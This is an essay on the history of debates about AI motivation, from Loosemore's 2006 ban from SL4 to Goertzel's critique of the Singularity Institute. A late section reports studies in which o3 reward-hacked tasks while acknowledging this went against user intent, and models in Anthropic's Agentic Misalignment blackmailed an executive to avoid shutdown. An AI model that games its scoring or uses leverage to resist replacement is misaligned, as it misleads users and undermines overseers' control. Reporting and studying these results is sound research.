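In a brief first answer, Yudkowsky called Loosemore's reading an old hypothesis "disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday", said that he had been summarising a literature of thousands of papers, and recommended two standard collections, *Judgment Under Uncertainty* and *Heuristics and Biases*. Loosemore protested that he had not made the argument Yudkowsky was attacking. He also objected to being told to read the literature, and listed researchers he had discussed these questions with or who he believed would agree with him, among them Mike Oaksford, Nick Chater, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. He had known Oaksford at the universities of Bangor and Warwick, and in 1987 he had studied the work of Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist of reasoning, at length.

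In the same message, Loosemore described trying another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems on himself. A die has four green faces and two red ones. Someone rolls it repeatedly, and the subject bets on which of three sequences will turn up. The first is RGRRR and the second is GRGRRR, which is the first with a G in front. Any series of rolls that contains the second must contain the first, and from any starting point the second is only two-thirds as likely. Most subjects nevertheless bet on the second, apparently because it has a larger share of greens and so looks more like the die. Loosemore did the same, and explained that he had been hurrying, had looked at the proportions of the colours, and had not noticed that one string was shorter.

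Yudkowsky replied on 25 August. He may have been returning to a defence written three months earlier, in May, since Loosemore had mentioned hearing about the fallacy "in the last week". Yudkowsky pointed out that Loosemore had offered the standard explanation as if it were an objection to it. Attending to the proportions of the colours *is* judgement by representativeness, and anyone who had read the first chapters of a book on the subject would have recognised it. He then looked up two of the people Loosemore had named, Oaksford and Johnson-Laird, and found no papers by them on heuristics and biases, the field that Tversky and Kahneman had founded. He concluded that Loosemore did not know the field existed, so he declined to say that Loosemore was "bluffing" and at this stage accused him only of ignorance.

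The next evening Loosemore reposted his past arguments in numbered parts, under the title *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006). He posted the second and ninth parts less than four minutes apart. The ninth repeated his message of 3 May almost word for word, including the remark that somebody might already have done the experiment. Under SL4's policy, members were not supposed to revisit old topics, so a moderator could have objected to the reposting alone, although none of the later accounts gives it as the reason for the ban.

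Loosemore then offered to submit the dispute to an outside expert. By his account, anyone on the list could propose the expert, and he would accept the ruling. Yudkowsky announced the ban shortly afterwards, in a message others have cited as number 15895 in the August 2006 archive. He later ordered an end to all discussion of the ban. Accounts of this last step come from the participants and from members who followed the quarrel, and they disagree about why it happened.

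### The accounts given in 2012

Most of them gave their versions almost six years later on LessWrong. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had published a long criticism of the Institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and Loosemore commented that it did not go far enough. Loosemore was by then teaching mathematics and physics at Wells College in New York State. He wrote that he had raised technical objections to the Institute's theory of machine motivation in 2005 and 2006, and that Yudkowsky had responded with a series of attacks that ended in slanderous denunciations and a ban. He called the Institute "cult-like" and said it "ruthlessly suppressed" dissent.

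Loosemore said the ban came when it did because he had proposed an outside expert and Yudkowsky needed to stop him. He also accused Yudkowsky of taking his words out of context in the ban message and attributing to him things he had not said. A former subscriber who had followed the quarrel at sixteen thought it very unlikely that Yudkowsky would lie in that way. Someone who had not heard of the affair before 2012 looked at Yudkowsky's side and saw no slanderous tirade.

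Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, believed that Loosemore had been banned from SL4 for dishonesty. He had said so on Facebook that April, after Loosemore complained that LessWrong had thrown his comments in the trash. Muehlhauser replied that readers had voted the comments down until the site hid them behind a link, and that nobody had deleted them. He called the complaint "misleading to the point of being dishonest" and compared it to the messages that had got Loosemore banned. Loosemore answered that there had been no dishonesty in 2006 and that Muehlhauser was treating an accusation as fact. He added that Muehlhauser had left out Loosemore's evidence when he reproduced the exchange on LessWrong. Muehlhauser said that he had only wanted readers to know what had happened, and that he regretted raising the matter.

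Yudkowsky wrote in another LessWrong thread that, by the time of the ban, Loosemore had been presenting himself as a seasoned cognitive science researcher with full knowledge of the Linda literature, a claim Yudkowsky called "obviously false". This was a harsher charge than he had made on 25 August, when he said Loosemore was too unfamiliar with the field to be bluffing about it. If the ban message did accuse Loosemore of dishonesty, as Muehlhauser implied, Yudkowsky had changed his mind within days.

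Other former members found fault with both men. One thought Yudkowsky "basically correct" about the psychology but considered the ban "more than a little bit disproportionate". He pointed out that another subscriber had wasted people's time for years with the same misunderstanding and had not been banned. A second said that Loosemore had disagreed often and undiplomatically, but that Yudkowsky had dismissed him as a stupid troll, "which he obviously was not", instead of dealing with his arguments. A newer reader who went through what survived of the debate concluded that Loosemore mostly did know what he was talking about but had been either somewhat dishonest or extremely imprecise.

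### Who was right about the psychology

Yudkowsky was right that Loosemore's idea was old and that psychologists had tested it. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman tried nearly the wording Loosemore recommended, changing the shorter option so that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. Of the 75 people who saw this version, 57% still chose the feminist bank teller. The bet on the die is also strong evidence against him, because it contains no "and" to misread.

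But 57% is well below 85%, which suggests that the wording did mislead some of the original students. After 1983, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued for years that subjects reasonably take "probable" in a non-mathematical sense, such as "plausible", and that many stop making the mistake when the question is about numbers of people. The linguistic explanation was still taught at universities a decade after the ban. Mascarenhas (2016), in *The role of linguistic interpretation in human failures of reasoning*, paired Linda with the question of whether a Scandinavian picked at random is more likely to have blond hair, or blond hair and blue eyes. The question reminds readers that every combination of hair and eye colour occurs.

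Yudkowsky later answered the objection more fully in an essay. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) quotes the essay alongside a discussion of Gigerenzer's dispute with Kahneman and Tversky. In it, Yudkowsky granted that "experiments are not beyond questioning", but complained that people try to dismiss a single unwelcome result by supposing that the subjects misunderstood the instructions. This is a fair criticism of Loosemore's May message, which proposed a misunderstanding without checking whether anyone had ruled it out.

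Yudkowsky's case against Loosemore's competence was weaker than his case against Loosemore's argument. He checked only two names from a longer list and passed over Tetlock and Mellers, who both study human judgement. Yudkowsky and Loosemore also agreed more than either admitted. Loosemore's larger claim was that the mental habits behind these mistakes belong to a powerful and useful system. Yudkowsky replied that, on the standard view, such habits were already considered rules of thumb that often work well, and that one school of researchers studies little else. This corrected Loosemore's account of the literature but did little to challenge his opinion of the human mind.

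So Loosemore's objection to the Linda experiment was *answered*, in the sense used here, before he was *excluded*. Nothing in the exchange shows that he was lying. He may have known a good deal about the psychology of reasoning and still been badly informed about one branch of it.

### The owner as judge

Even if Yudkowsky was right in the argument, he may have been the wrong person to ban his opponent. He owned the list and had been in a personal quarrel with Loosemore for days, perhaps months. One reader in 2012 thought that neither side had behaved well, but that no honourable person would use the power to ban against his own main antagonist.

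Other mailing lists at the time let people appeal to someone other than the moderator. The Extropians list, where Yudkowsky had been a prominent member, had done so since at least 1996. In the autumn of 2006, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, dealt with a suspension from its general discussion list. Officers called sergeants-at-arms had suspended a man, and he complained to a different body, the Internet Architecture Board. *Complaints about suspension from the ietf@ietf.org mailing list* (Daigle, 2006) gave him the board's decision three weeks after his second complaint. The board, which was not party to the quarrel, cited a published rule and upheld the suspension.

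SL4 was a private list with a few hundred readers at most, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to have an appeals board. Members had also had notice for years, through the list's policy, that moderators would remove people at their own discretion. Yudkowsky could still have asked an uninvolved member to decide, or stopped replying. The order to end discussion made matters worse because it prevented members from questioning the decision in the one place where all of them would have seen the questions.

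Some readers in 2012 found Loosemore's proposal to consult an outside expert itself obnoxious, because they thought facts and logic should settle a scientific argument. But Yudkowsky's message of 25 August relied heavily on the authority of a field, and asking someone from that field what it had found would have been a reasonable way to check his claims. An expert could not have decided, though, whether Loosemore's conduct justified removing him.

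### Whether AI was the subject

Loosemore told LessWrong that his trouble on SL4 came from criticising the Institute's ideas about AI. The surviving messages only partly support this. Yudkowsky's reply of 25 August is about psychology and Loosemore's knowledge of it, and does not mention machine motivation. But in May Loosemore had drawn a conclusion about AI researchers from the Linda experiment, and the second part of his August repost, headed "The Complex Systems Critique of AI", had nothing to do with Linda. It described how systems made of many simple parts that exchange messages and adapt sometimes behave in unexpected ways. Loosemore evidently saw the quarrel over probability as part of a larger disagreement about how minds work.

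Yudkowsky's treatment of Hibbard that summer is evidence against the idea that he banned people for disputing the Institute's view of AI. Hibbard attacked that view directly, and on 6 June Yudkowsky sent a detailed answer to SL4 and copied it to three other lists. Muehlhauser made a similar point about himself in 2012. He had disagreed with Yudkowsky at length on matters fundamental to the Institute, and Yudkowsky had still proposed him as its director.

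Neither case shows what Yudkowsky was thinking when he banned Loosemore. A sympathetic reader suggested to Loosemore that Yudkowsky had been more hostile to him than to other critics, so his experience was a poor guide to how the Institute treated dissent. Loosemore rejected this, saying that the ban had followed a long run of derogatory remarks and that six years of attacks had come after it. Yudkowsky had most likely lost patience with Loosemore's manner and what he saw as false expertise, in a dispute that both men knew had consequences for AI. That makes the ban personal, but not good evidence of a rule against the objection.

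### Did members leave?

The witness who said Loosemore was "obviously" not a troll also said that SL4's traffic fell for months after the ban, probably because most participants were disgusted. Many of them, according to the witness, moved to a new list started by Ben Goertzel. One reader in the 2012 discussion took this as fairly strong evidence that Loosemore's complaint was legitimate. Another replied that people sometimes withdraw from a list after any public row, but agreed that it counted in Loosemore's favour.

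The claim of an exodus from SL4 after the ban rests on the recollection of one member, who gave no figures. If the archive's message numbers run in sequence, the list carried about nine messages a day between 3 May and 25 August 2006, and any fall could be measured against that rate. But even a sharp drop that winter would be hard to attribute to the ban, because in November 2006, less than three months later, Overcoming Bias opened and Yudkowsky began writing there. Former subscribers later said SL4's good conversations took place before that blog opened, and the list went on losing members slowly, as similar lists did. The ban may have driven some people away or hastened a decline that was coming anyway.

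### A ban as a reference

People still brought up the ban after it had stopped restricting Loosemore. He and Goertzel wrote the opening chapter of a book on the singularity, and he could post on LessWrong, where readers upvoted some of his comments in early 2012. But he complained that supporters of the Institute kept entering his discussions to announce that Yudkowsky had once banned him. The Facebook exchange with Muehlhauser is a documented example.

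Yudkowsky used the episode in the same way. In the thread where he gave his version of the ban, he had warned readers, in insulting terms, not to spend much time arguing with Loosemore. When somebody objected that Loosemore had published on AI, Yudkowsky questioned the publications and brought up the 2006 ban. A third participant checked and found no listing for Loosemore in the main index of mathematical papers, but did find some substantial work in neighbouring fields. This participant thought that Loosemore was wrong about much of AI, and that both men were letting an old grudge get in the way of a worthwhile discussion.

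Loosemore's own conduct contributed to this. He made serious accusations without linking to the messages, insulted people who answered him, and said he visited LessWrong only to be entertained by its irrationality. One reader upvoted his comment on Karnofsky's post because the criticism seemed reasonable, then changed the vote after reading his replies. Another advised him to make his technical case under a pseudonym, without mentioning his credentials, censorship or Richard Loosemore.

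## Loosemore's objection: would an intelligent machine misread its own goal?

Apart from the quarrel over Linda, Richard Loosemore had two objections to the dominant framing, which he went on developing for years after Yudkowsky banned him. First, he held that a mind driven by a single explicit goal would be too unstable to become intelligent, whereas a mind whose motives were spread over thousands of small influences could be both intelligent and safe. Second, he disputed a familiar kind of warning, in which people tell an AI to make them happy and it drugs them all. He argued that a machine clever enough to do this would notice that nobody had meant it. Loosemore often conflated the two objections, but they need different evidence, and his opponents spent far more effort on the second.

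### Thousands of weak constraints

The dominant framing based its idea of motivation on older AI planning programs. These store a goal as a statement in a formal language, break it into subgoals and work through them, a design Loosemore called a goal stack. He discussed it on Goertzel's AGI list around 2008, after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal-driven AI would try to improve itself, acquire resources and resist being switched off. Loosemore accepted that a goal stack works when the goal is as exact as putting a red pyramid on a green block. But a goal like "Improve Thyself" has to be interpreted, and he thought a machine could interpret it in endless ways. Nobody had built a general intelligence this way, so he saw no basis for saying how one would behave.

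His alternative came from connectionism, a school of psychology and AI that models thinking as the activity of many simple, interacting units. Loosemore (2011), in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, a message to the extropy-chat list, described the mind as a swarm of simple agents that keep adjusting to fit their neighbours, a process he called weak constraint relaxation. The constraints are weak because the system can violate any one of them if enough others pull the opposite way. Outside signals hold some agents, such as those connected to the eye, fixed, and larger structures form around them. The motivation system plays a similar role, as a diffuse collection of agents that push the whole swarm towards wanting certain things.

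Loosemore conceded that people, who already work this way, are not safe. He blamed evolution for giving them modules for selfishness and aggression alongside the kinder ones, and thought engineers could leave the harmful modules out. He claimed the resulting machine would develop new ideas about how to behave only if they fitted its original sympathy for people, and would preserve this sympathy if it redesigned itself. He also thought accidental damage would almost never make it violent, just as a cosmic ray will not give anybody a working third arm.

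His argument can be set out like this:

1. A general intelligence has to take account of a great deal of context at once and tolerate noise and error.
2. A machine governed by one explicit goal cannot do so reliably, because a mistake in the goal or its interpretation affects everything the machine does.
3. A network of weak constraints can do so, as human minds show.
4. In such a network the motives support one another, so no single fault can overturn them.
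5. A machine that becomes intelligent will therefore be a network of this kind, and if it starts with kind motives, it will keep them.

To support the third step, Loosemore (2014) wrote in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that there were no human-level machines of the logical type and "approximately seven billion" intelligences of the other type. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the behaviour of logical machines inevitable. It does little to support the fourth step, though, because people's loyalties and characters do change, sometimes after a single injury or conversion.

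A member of the AGI list had a mathematical objection. Suppose a system has n urges, that uᵢ(x) measures how well an outcome x satisfies urge i, and that wᵢ is the strength of that urge. Then the system has a utility function after all:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

If the system is trying to satisfy its urges as well as it can, he argued, it is maximising U, and the contrast between one goal and thousands disappears. One possible answer, from Loosemore's 2014 paper, is that a swarm might never calculate U, or might calculate it without relying on it. An observer could then use U to describe the system even though U did not steer it. The same member's more practical worry was that people who wanted a self-improving machine would be tempted to add a mechanism for making the whole system more efficient. Loosemore's design was safer without one, and adding it would bring back the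 single point of failure.

The Singularity Institute preferred explicit goals because it hoped to prove that a machine would keep them. In October 2005 Loosemore told SL4 that proofs were for mathematicians, and that proving how an AI would behave made as much sense as proving that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Michael Wilson, another member, replied that machines with verifiable behaviour would have to be more like software than living things. Neither side had a working example. Loosemore later told LessWrong readers that he had not made most of his design public, so his critics could not test it. He posted a version of his paper there, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, and admitted in a comment on it that he had not given enough detail about swarms to deal with the whole topic.

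Like Loosemore, the AI researcher Pei Wang distrusted a single dominant goal. He argued in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* that everybody has some goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs. His remedy, for people and machines alike, was to keep such goals from becoming dominant rather than prevent them from forming.

### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Loosemore wrote the 2014 paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society. Its title came from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had suggested in the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser had described people rewired to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore added Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces and Omohundro's resource-acquiring machines, and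 argued that all four scenarios contained the same mistake.

He thought their inventors were imagining what he called a Canonical Logical AI, which stores its knowledge as propositions with degrees of truth, reasons by fixed rules and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. He said they also assumed that once this machine had reached a conclusion, it would never ask whether its reasoning was wrong. He named this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He objected that the machine would know that its abstract concepts were imprecise, its information went out of date, its probabilities contained errors and engineers kept revising its reasoning engine. It would also have to stop many searches before finishing them, so an answer might depend on where it stopped.

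Loosemore then imagined the programmers telling the Nanny that its plan for the drip was a perfect example of a design error. The story works, he wrote, only if the machine replies "I don't care". His premises and conclusion are roughly these:

1. A machine able to overpower humanity must understand the world very well, including people.
2. It would therefore know that its reasoning can fail, and that its makers regard the drip as such a failure.
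3. If it went ahead anyway, its conduct would contradict its knowledge.
4. No coherent superintelligence could tolerate that contradiction.
5. The machine would therefore abandon the plan, and would probably rebuild itself as a network of weak constraints.

The 2014 abstract predicted that the machine would "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe". In the more cautious abstract of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* on LessWrong, Loosemore expected the machine to become "less unstable, and (probably) safer".

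The first two premises are reasonable, and his opponents largely accepted them. The third is weak because a machine can believe "my makers did not want this" and still have the goal "maximise dopamine" without contradicting itself. The belief describes what its makers want, while the goal determines what the machine does.

### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Brian Atkins, one of the Singularity Institute's founders, had made this point to Loosemore nine years before the paper. In August 2005, Loosemore argued on SL4 that an AI able to inspect its own motives could outgrow them. Atkins answered that a machine that wanted only to make paperclips would not override that goal, "because that isn't what it wants".

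Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, replied with an example from his own life. Under stress he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and afterwards he wished he could switch off his anger permanently. He said this wish came "from pure self-knowledge" and not from any further motive. A simpler explanation is that he loved his son. Without that love, he would still have known that he shouted, and perhaps why, but he would have had no reason to stop.

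In the same message he considered an AI built with curiosity as its only motive. He thought it would realise that some motives it might adopt could end up destroying all sentient life, while compassion would not, and it would lean towards compassion. He called this a slight inclination, not a law of nature. But he also said the machine would have "no criteria either way", and if so, it is hard to see where the inclination would come from.

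The best-known reply, Rob Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care", appeared on LessWrong in 2013. Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, was answering "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", an article in which Loosemore had written that an AI confused enough to interpret "maximise human pleasure" as an order to drug people would never have become powerful. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand people's wishes, perhaps better than they did. But he argued that it would grow out of a much simpler program, the seed, and that programmers would have to give the seed its goals before it understood much.

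Bensinger replied that even if programmers told the seed to adopt the right values once it was clever enough to work them out, they would still have to define "the right values" in code. If they got that slightly wrong, their error would guide everything the machine later became. The machine would eventually understand the error but would have no motive to correct it. MIRI's research agenda later used human beings to illustrate the same gap between understanding and motive. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

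A LessWrong reader applied this to the section of Loosemore's paper titled *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*. The reader wrote that the machine in Yudkowsky's stories does not have to think itself infallible. It can listen to the protests, update its beliefs and understand that its programmers now see its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody has programmed it to want what its programmers want.

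Loosemore called Bensinger's argument a red herring. He said he had taken his scenario from people like Muehlhauser, who described a machine that was sincerely trying to make people happy. He also suggested that the goal should include a check. The machine would compare each plan with the description its makers had given and shut down the goal code for adjustment if the two disagreed. Because the check would be part of the goal, the machine would have no reason to evade it.

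His critics did not think this solved the problem. One answered that if the machine chose the drip, its goal had never been happiness, but something that had looked the same until then. On this view, the difficulty was giving the machine the intended goal, which Loosemore had assumed was already done. Another asked how anyone would program the check, since a machine without human values would either halt at every new idea or miss some of the inconsistencies that people cared about.

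So the reply defeats the claim that understanding is enough, but it does not affect much of Loosemore's position. If engineers can make a machine want to do what they mean, its intelligence will help it do so. Bensinger accepted this, but thought that making a machine want this was the solution to the whole problem: "The clever hack that makes further Friendliness research unnecessary is Friendliness."

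Bensinger's essay did not refute the argument for weak constraints either. He was describing a machine whose utility function programmers had written, and Loosemore doubted that such a machine could ever become intelligent. Another LessWrong reader made a more relevant argument, that any design can learn to game its own preferences. A mind organised like a congress, for example, could keep creating voters who were delighted with the plan to create more voters. This shows that having many motives does not guarantee safety, but it does not show how likely such a failure is. Loosemore replied that the scenarios offered against him all used machines with failure built in, and that his opponents now had to find one that could get past a massive set of constraints. Somebody else replied that the scenarios were only illustrations. A commenter on *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* argued that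 there will be many ways to fail, and that nobody can list them all in advance.

Bensinger's reply also assumed that programmers would settle the machine's goal while it was still too simple to understand them. If machines understood language long before they became dangerous, programmers could use that understanding while they were still shaping the goal.

### What GPT-4 understood

Language models did acquire this understanding early. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI should therefore consider alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, somewhat easier than it once did. His example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

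Barnett's argument distinguishes between a machine understanding human values, giving people a usable measure of how good an outcome is, and wanting good outcomes. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about anyone. His argument was about the measure. A machine that understands values could lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 would answer questions about which outcomes were good or bad nearly as reliably as an ordinary person. He expected developers would soon be able to use such answers as the "human value function" that a machine should maximise.

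MIRI's staff had often described this part as difficult. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares illustrated the difficulty with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Mickey's instruction had left out other things he cared about, and Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future models to fail so dramatically at tasks like this. He guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before they matched people in general, too late to help. Bensinger confirmed part of this. He said that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such language ability so early, and that it had changed some of their models of AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised somebody else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

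Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting something into the machine's preferences, and he had stressed how complicated human wishes are because complicated things are harder to put there than simple ones. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which improve a part that had never been the obstacle. Barnett replied that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

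Soares objected to using ordinary people as the standard of comparison. He said they cannot directly state a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to optimise, so a model that matches them cannot either. He thought the best approach was probably indirect, such as having the machine do whatever careful people would conclude it should do, but that most of the problem was getting a machine to pursue any chosen goal at all. He also predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1991 would not come up with this indirect approach when asked what superintelligent machines should do.

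Someone else compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answered what was good. An opponent replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system making the decision. Another participant asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thought it possible that the model understood morality without caring about it, but found it more plausible that its good behaviour had generalised, as one might expect of a person. Another participant replied that better understanding makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, so it doesn't ensure that the intended goal becomes easier to reach *relative to its rivals*, which is what's required.

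Barnett has the stronger argument about the *Fantasia* example, which does concern an instruction that leaves things out. But MIRI's staff are right that this success does not show what a model will do when it could gain by ignoring the instruction.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in the online supplement to their 2025 book. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, they agree that such training makes humanlike ideas more prominent in a model's thinking, but add that "this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the spelling, which improves the odds astronomically but still leaves them hopeless. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they suggest that a superintelligence with a few humanlike drives might preserve humanity only in an edited form. *Curiosity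 Isn't Convergent* rejects an idea close to what Loosemore believed in 2005, that a mind clever enough to understand suffering must care about it.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien motives, or even slightly flawed human ones, would be a problem in the machines that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But it argues that an AI that safely follows instructions mainly needs motives that lead it to reject any option of going rogue, and that this leaves much more room for error. This view is closer to Loosemore's hopes for a forgiving design, although it does not depend on his theory of swarms.

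### Models that know and do it anyway

Researchers can now test whether a model that understands its user's intentions will follow them. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. OpenAI's model o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. In one task, o3 had to find a faster way to fine-tune a language model, and it cheated in all 21 attempts. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it said no every time.

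An answer given afterwards does not prove that the model had the user's intentions in mind while it was cheating. But in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), some of the models tested wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then attempted it. The study put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm, where an executive with a secret affair planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs of one version of the scenario. The scenario was contrived and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the percentage is a poor guide to everyday use.

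These results count heavily against the Maverick Nanny argument, even though Loosemore was writing about coherent superintelligences, which these models were not. He expected knowledge of the makers' intentions to prevent the behaviour, but here the knowledge was present and the behaviour continued. The results do not fully match Bensinger's picture either. Nobody wrote a utility function for o3, and it did what users wanted in most runs, so whatever goals it had learned varied with the task.

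A 2025 experiment also indirectly tested Loosemore's claim that accidental damage would not make a network violent. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The retrained model gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. Language models are not the machines Loosemore had in mind, and the retraining was deliberate, unlike damage from a cosmic ray. Still, language models are large networks without a single written goal, and this narrow training broadly changed the model's apparent motives.

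### Who took up the idea

People continued to debate Loosemore's idea after Yudkowsky banned him from SL4. Loosemore presented it at an academic symposium and posted the whole paper on LessWrong, where he reported "extremely thoughtful discussion" and mostly constructive comments, along with a net loss of 13 karma points in a couple of days. Bensinger's essay, written to answer Loosemore, quotes him by name. Ten years later Barnett examined that essay closely without mentioning Loosemore, and Yudkowsky and Soares replied to Barnett by arguing from MIRI's past statements.

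Atkins *answered* the Maverick Nanny argument, and Bensinger later did so more fully. The argument for weak constraints is harder to classify. Loosemore was right that the first broadly capable machines would be networks of simple units, not logical reasoners with a written goal. He took this view from the connectionists of the 1980s, and he referred LessWrong readers to the early work of one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research also led to modern language models. The engineers who built those models did not need Loosemore's work. The closest label is *rediscovered*, although a shared source explains the resemblance better than chance does. The label applies only to his view of how intelligence would be built, because the stable kindness he expected to come with it has not appeared on its own.

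## Critics with forums of their own: Ben Goertzel and Robin Hanson

Loosemore still had somewhere to argue after 2006, partly because Ben Goertzel ran his own mailing list. Goertzel and the economist Robin Hanson both rejected parts of the dominant framing of AI risk, and each controlled a place to publish, so Yudkowsky had no power to remove them.

Goertzel had disagreed with Yudkowsky since SL4's first year. In 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that Goertzel seemed to expect an AI that became more intelligent slowly and worked "within the context of a human economy". He hoped to persuade Goertzel otherwise, or at least to get him to design for a rapid rise in intelligence in case it happened. By January 2005 he was blunter, saying that if Novamente, the system Goertzel's company was building, "should ever cross the finish line, we all die".

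In 2008 the Singularity Institute nevertheless joined Goertzel's company in paying to start OpenCog, an open-source AI project based partly on Novamente's code, and he became the Institute's Director of Research. By his own account, OpenCog was the only research he directed there, and he gave up the title after the Institute lost interest in the project. He was still an adviser to the Institute when he published his main criticism of it in 2010.

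### The AGI list and its owner

Goertzel later recalled starting two lists in 2004, one about building AGI and one about the singularity. The AGI list must be older, because Hibbard sent it his critique of the Institute in May 2003. The Singularity list was running by the first week of October 2006, when Mahoney (2006), in *Counter-argument*, replied there to an article on the failures of AI. He agreed that hand-written symbolic rules had failed and said that a machine would need to learn from a rich source of data. That reply came about five weeks after Loosemore's ban, so the Singularity list may be the one that some of SL4's members left for, though Goertzel could have opened it earlier.

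Goertzel eventually shared the running of both lists with others, and he let Loosemore post. In 2008 Loosemore was again explaining his "complex systems problem" to the AGI list, and complaining that people had always been confused about what he meant.

By that October the members were arguing about whether Goertzel's project could work. He thought a couple of dozen people could build a general AI in five to ten years by giving it a real or simulated body and teaching it human language. One member called the estimate "outrageous" and said nobody had solved a single problem of general intelligence. Another said researchers had tried this strategy many times and always failed. Goertzel replied that they had never tried it seriously, because robots and virtual worlds were still too primitive.

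Later that month he proposed narrowing the list's topics. In a message to members, he divided their conversations into those about how to build a general AI on existing computers and those about whether this was possible. He said the second kind bored him because it rarely contained anything new, and he feared it was driving away people who wanted to build something. He suggested making it off topic and perhaps giving it a separate list. His examples of this kind included arguments from exotic physics and Loosemore's complex systems problem.

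Members of SL4 would have recognised the reasoning of an owner who had heard certain objections many times, considered them answered, and wanted them to stop. Goertzel was gentler than Yudkowsky had been, because he asked for opinions before acting and targeted a subject instead of a person. But his proposal had the same weakness as SL4's rule against rehashing the basics. Loosemore did not think general AI was impossible, but he thought people were designing it the wrong way. Whether that objection belonged under "how" or "whether" depended on who was sorting the messages.

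Goertzel's usual tolerance also had drawbacks. A LessWrong reader who had admired him looked through the list's archive and was alarmed to find him patiently discussing what the reader considered nonsense about the dimensions of neurons.

### The "Scary Idea"

In the autumn of 2010 Goertzel wrote about OpenCog on his blog, and people influenced by the Institute filled the comments. Several told him that building an AI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone, and one compared it to committing the Holocaust. He answered some of them in the comments and then wrote a longer reply.

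Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, agreed that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. What he rejected was the claim that it was *highly likely* to do so unless its makers first had a design that was provably safe, or something close to it. He said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself from four ideas he had often heard:

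1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it rapidly improves itself and people can't stop it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

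He granted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible but was unsure of it, since great intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with other beings. He doubted the second because human values had changed throughout history and already took many forms, which suggested to him that they were robust. On the third, he thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no firm opinion on the fourth, and thought the probability would depend on features of the AI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early versions.

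Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about an ideal computer applies to a physical one only if the current laws of physics are right. Someone would still have to define "friendliness" as an exact mathematical goal, but people know their values mostly through practice and feeling and can't write that knowledge down. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goal, but it needed far too much computing power to be built. He suspected that any mind running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

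Goertzel's alternative was to build artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants, game characters and household robots, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and stop dangerous technologies. He was more worried about malicious people using early systems than about a sudden takeoff. He also thought delay would do harm, because people would die of diseases that advanced AI could cure.

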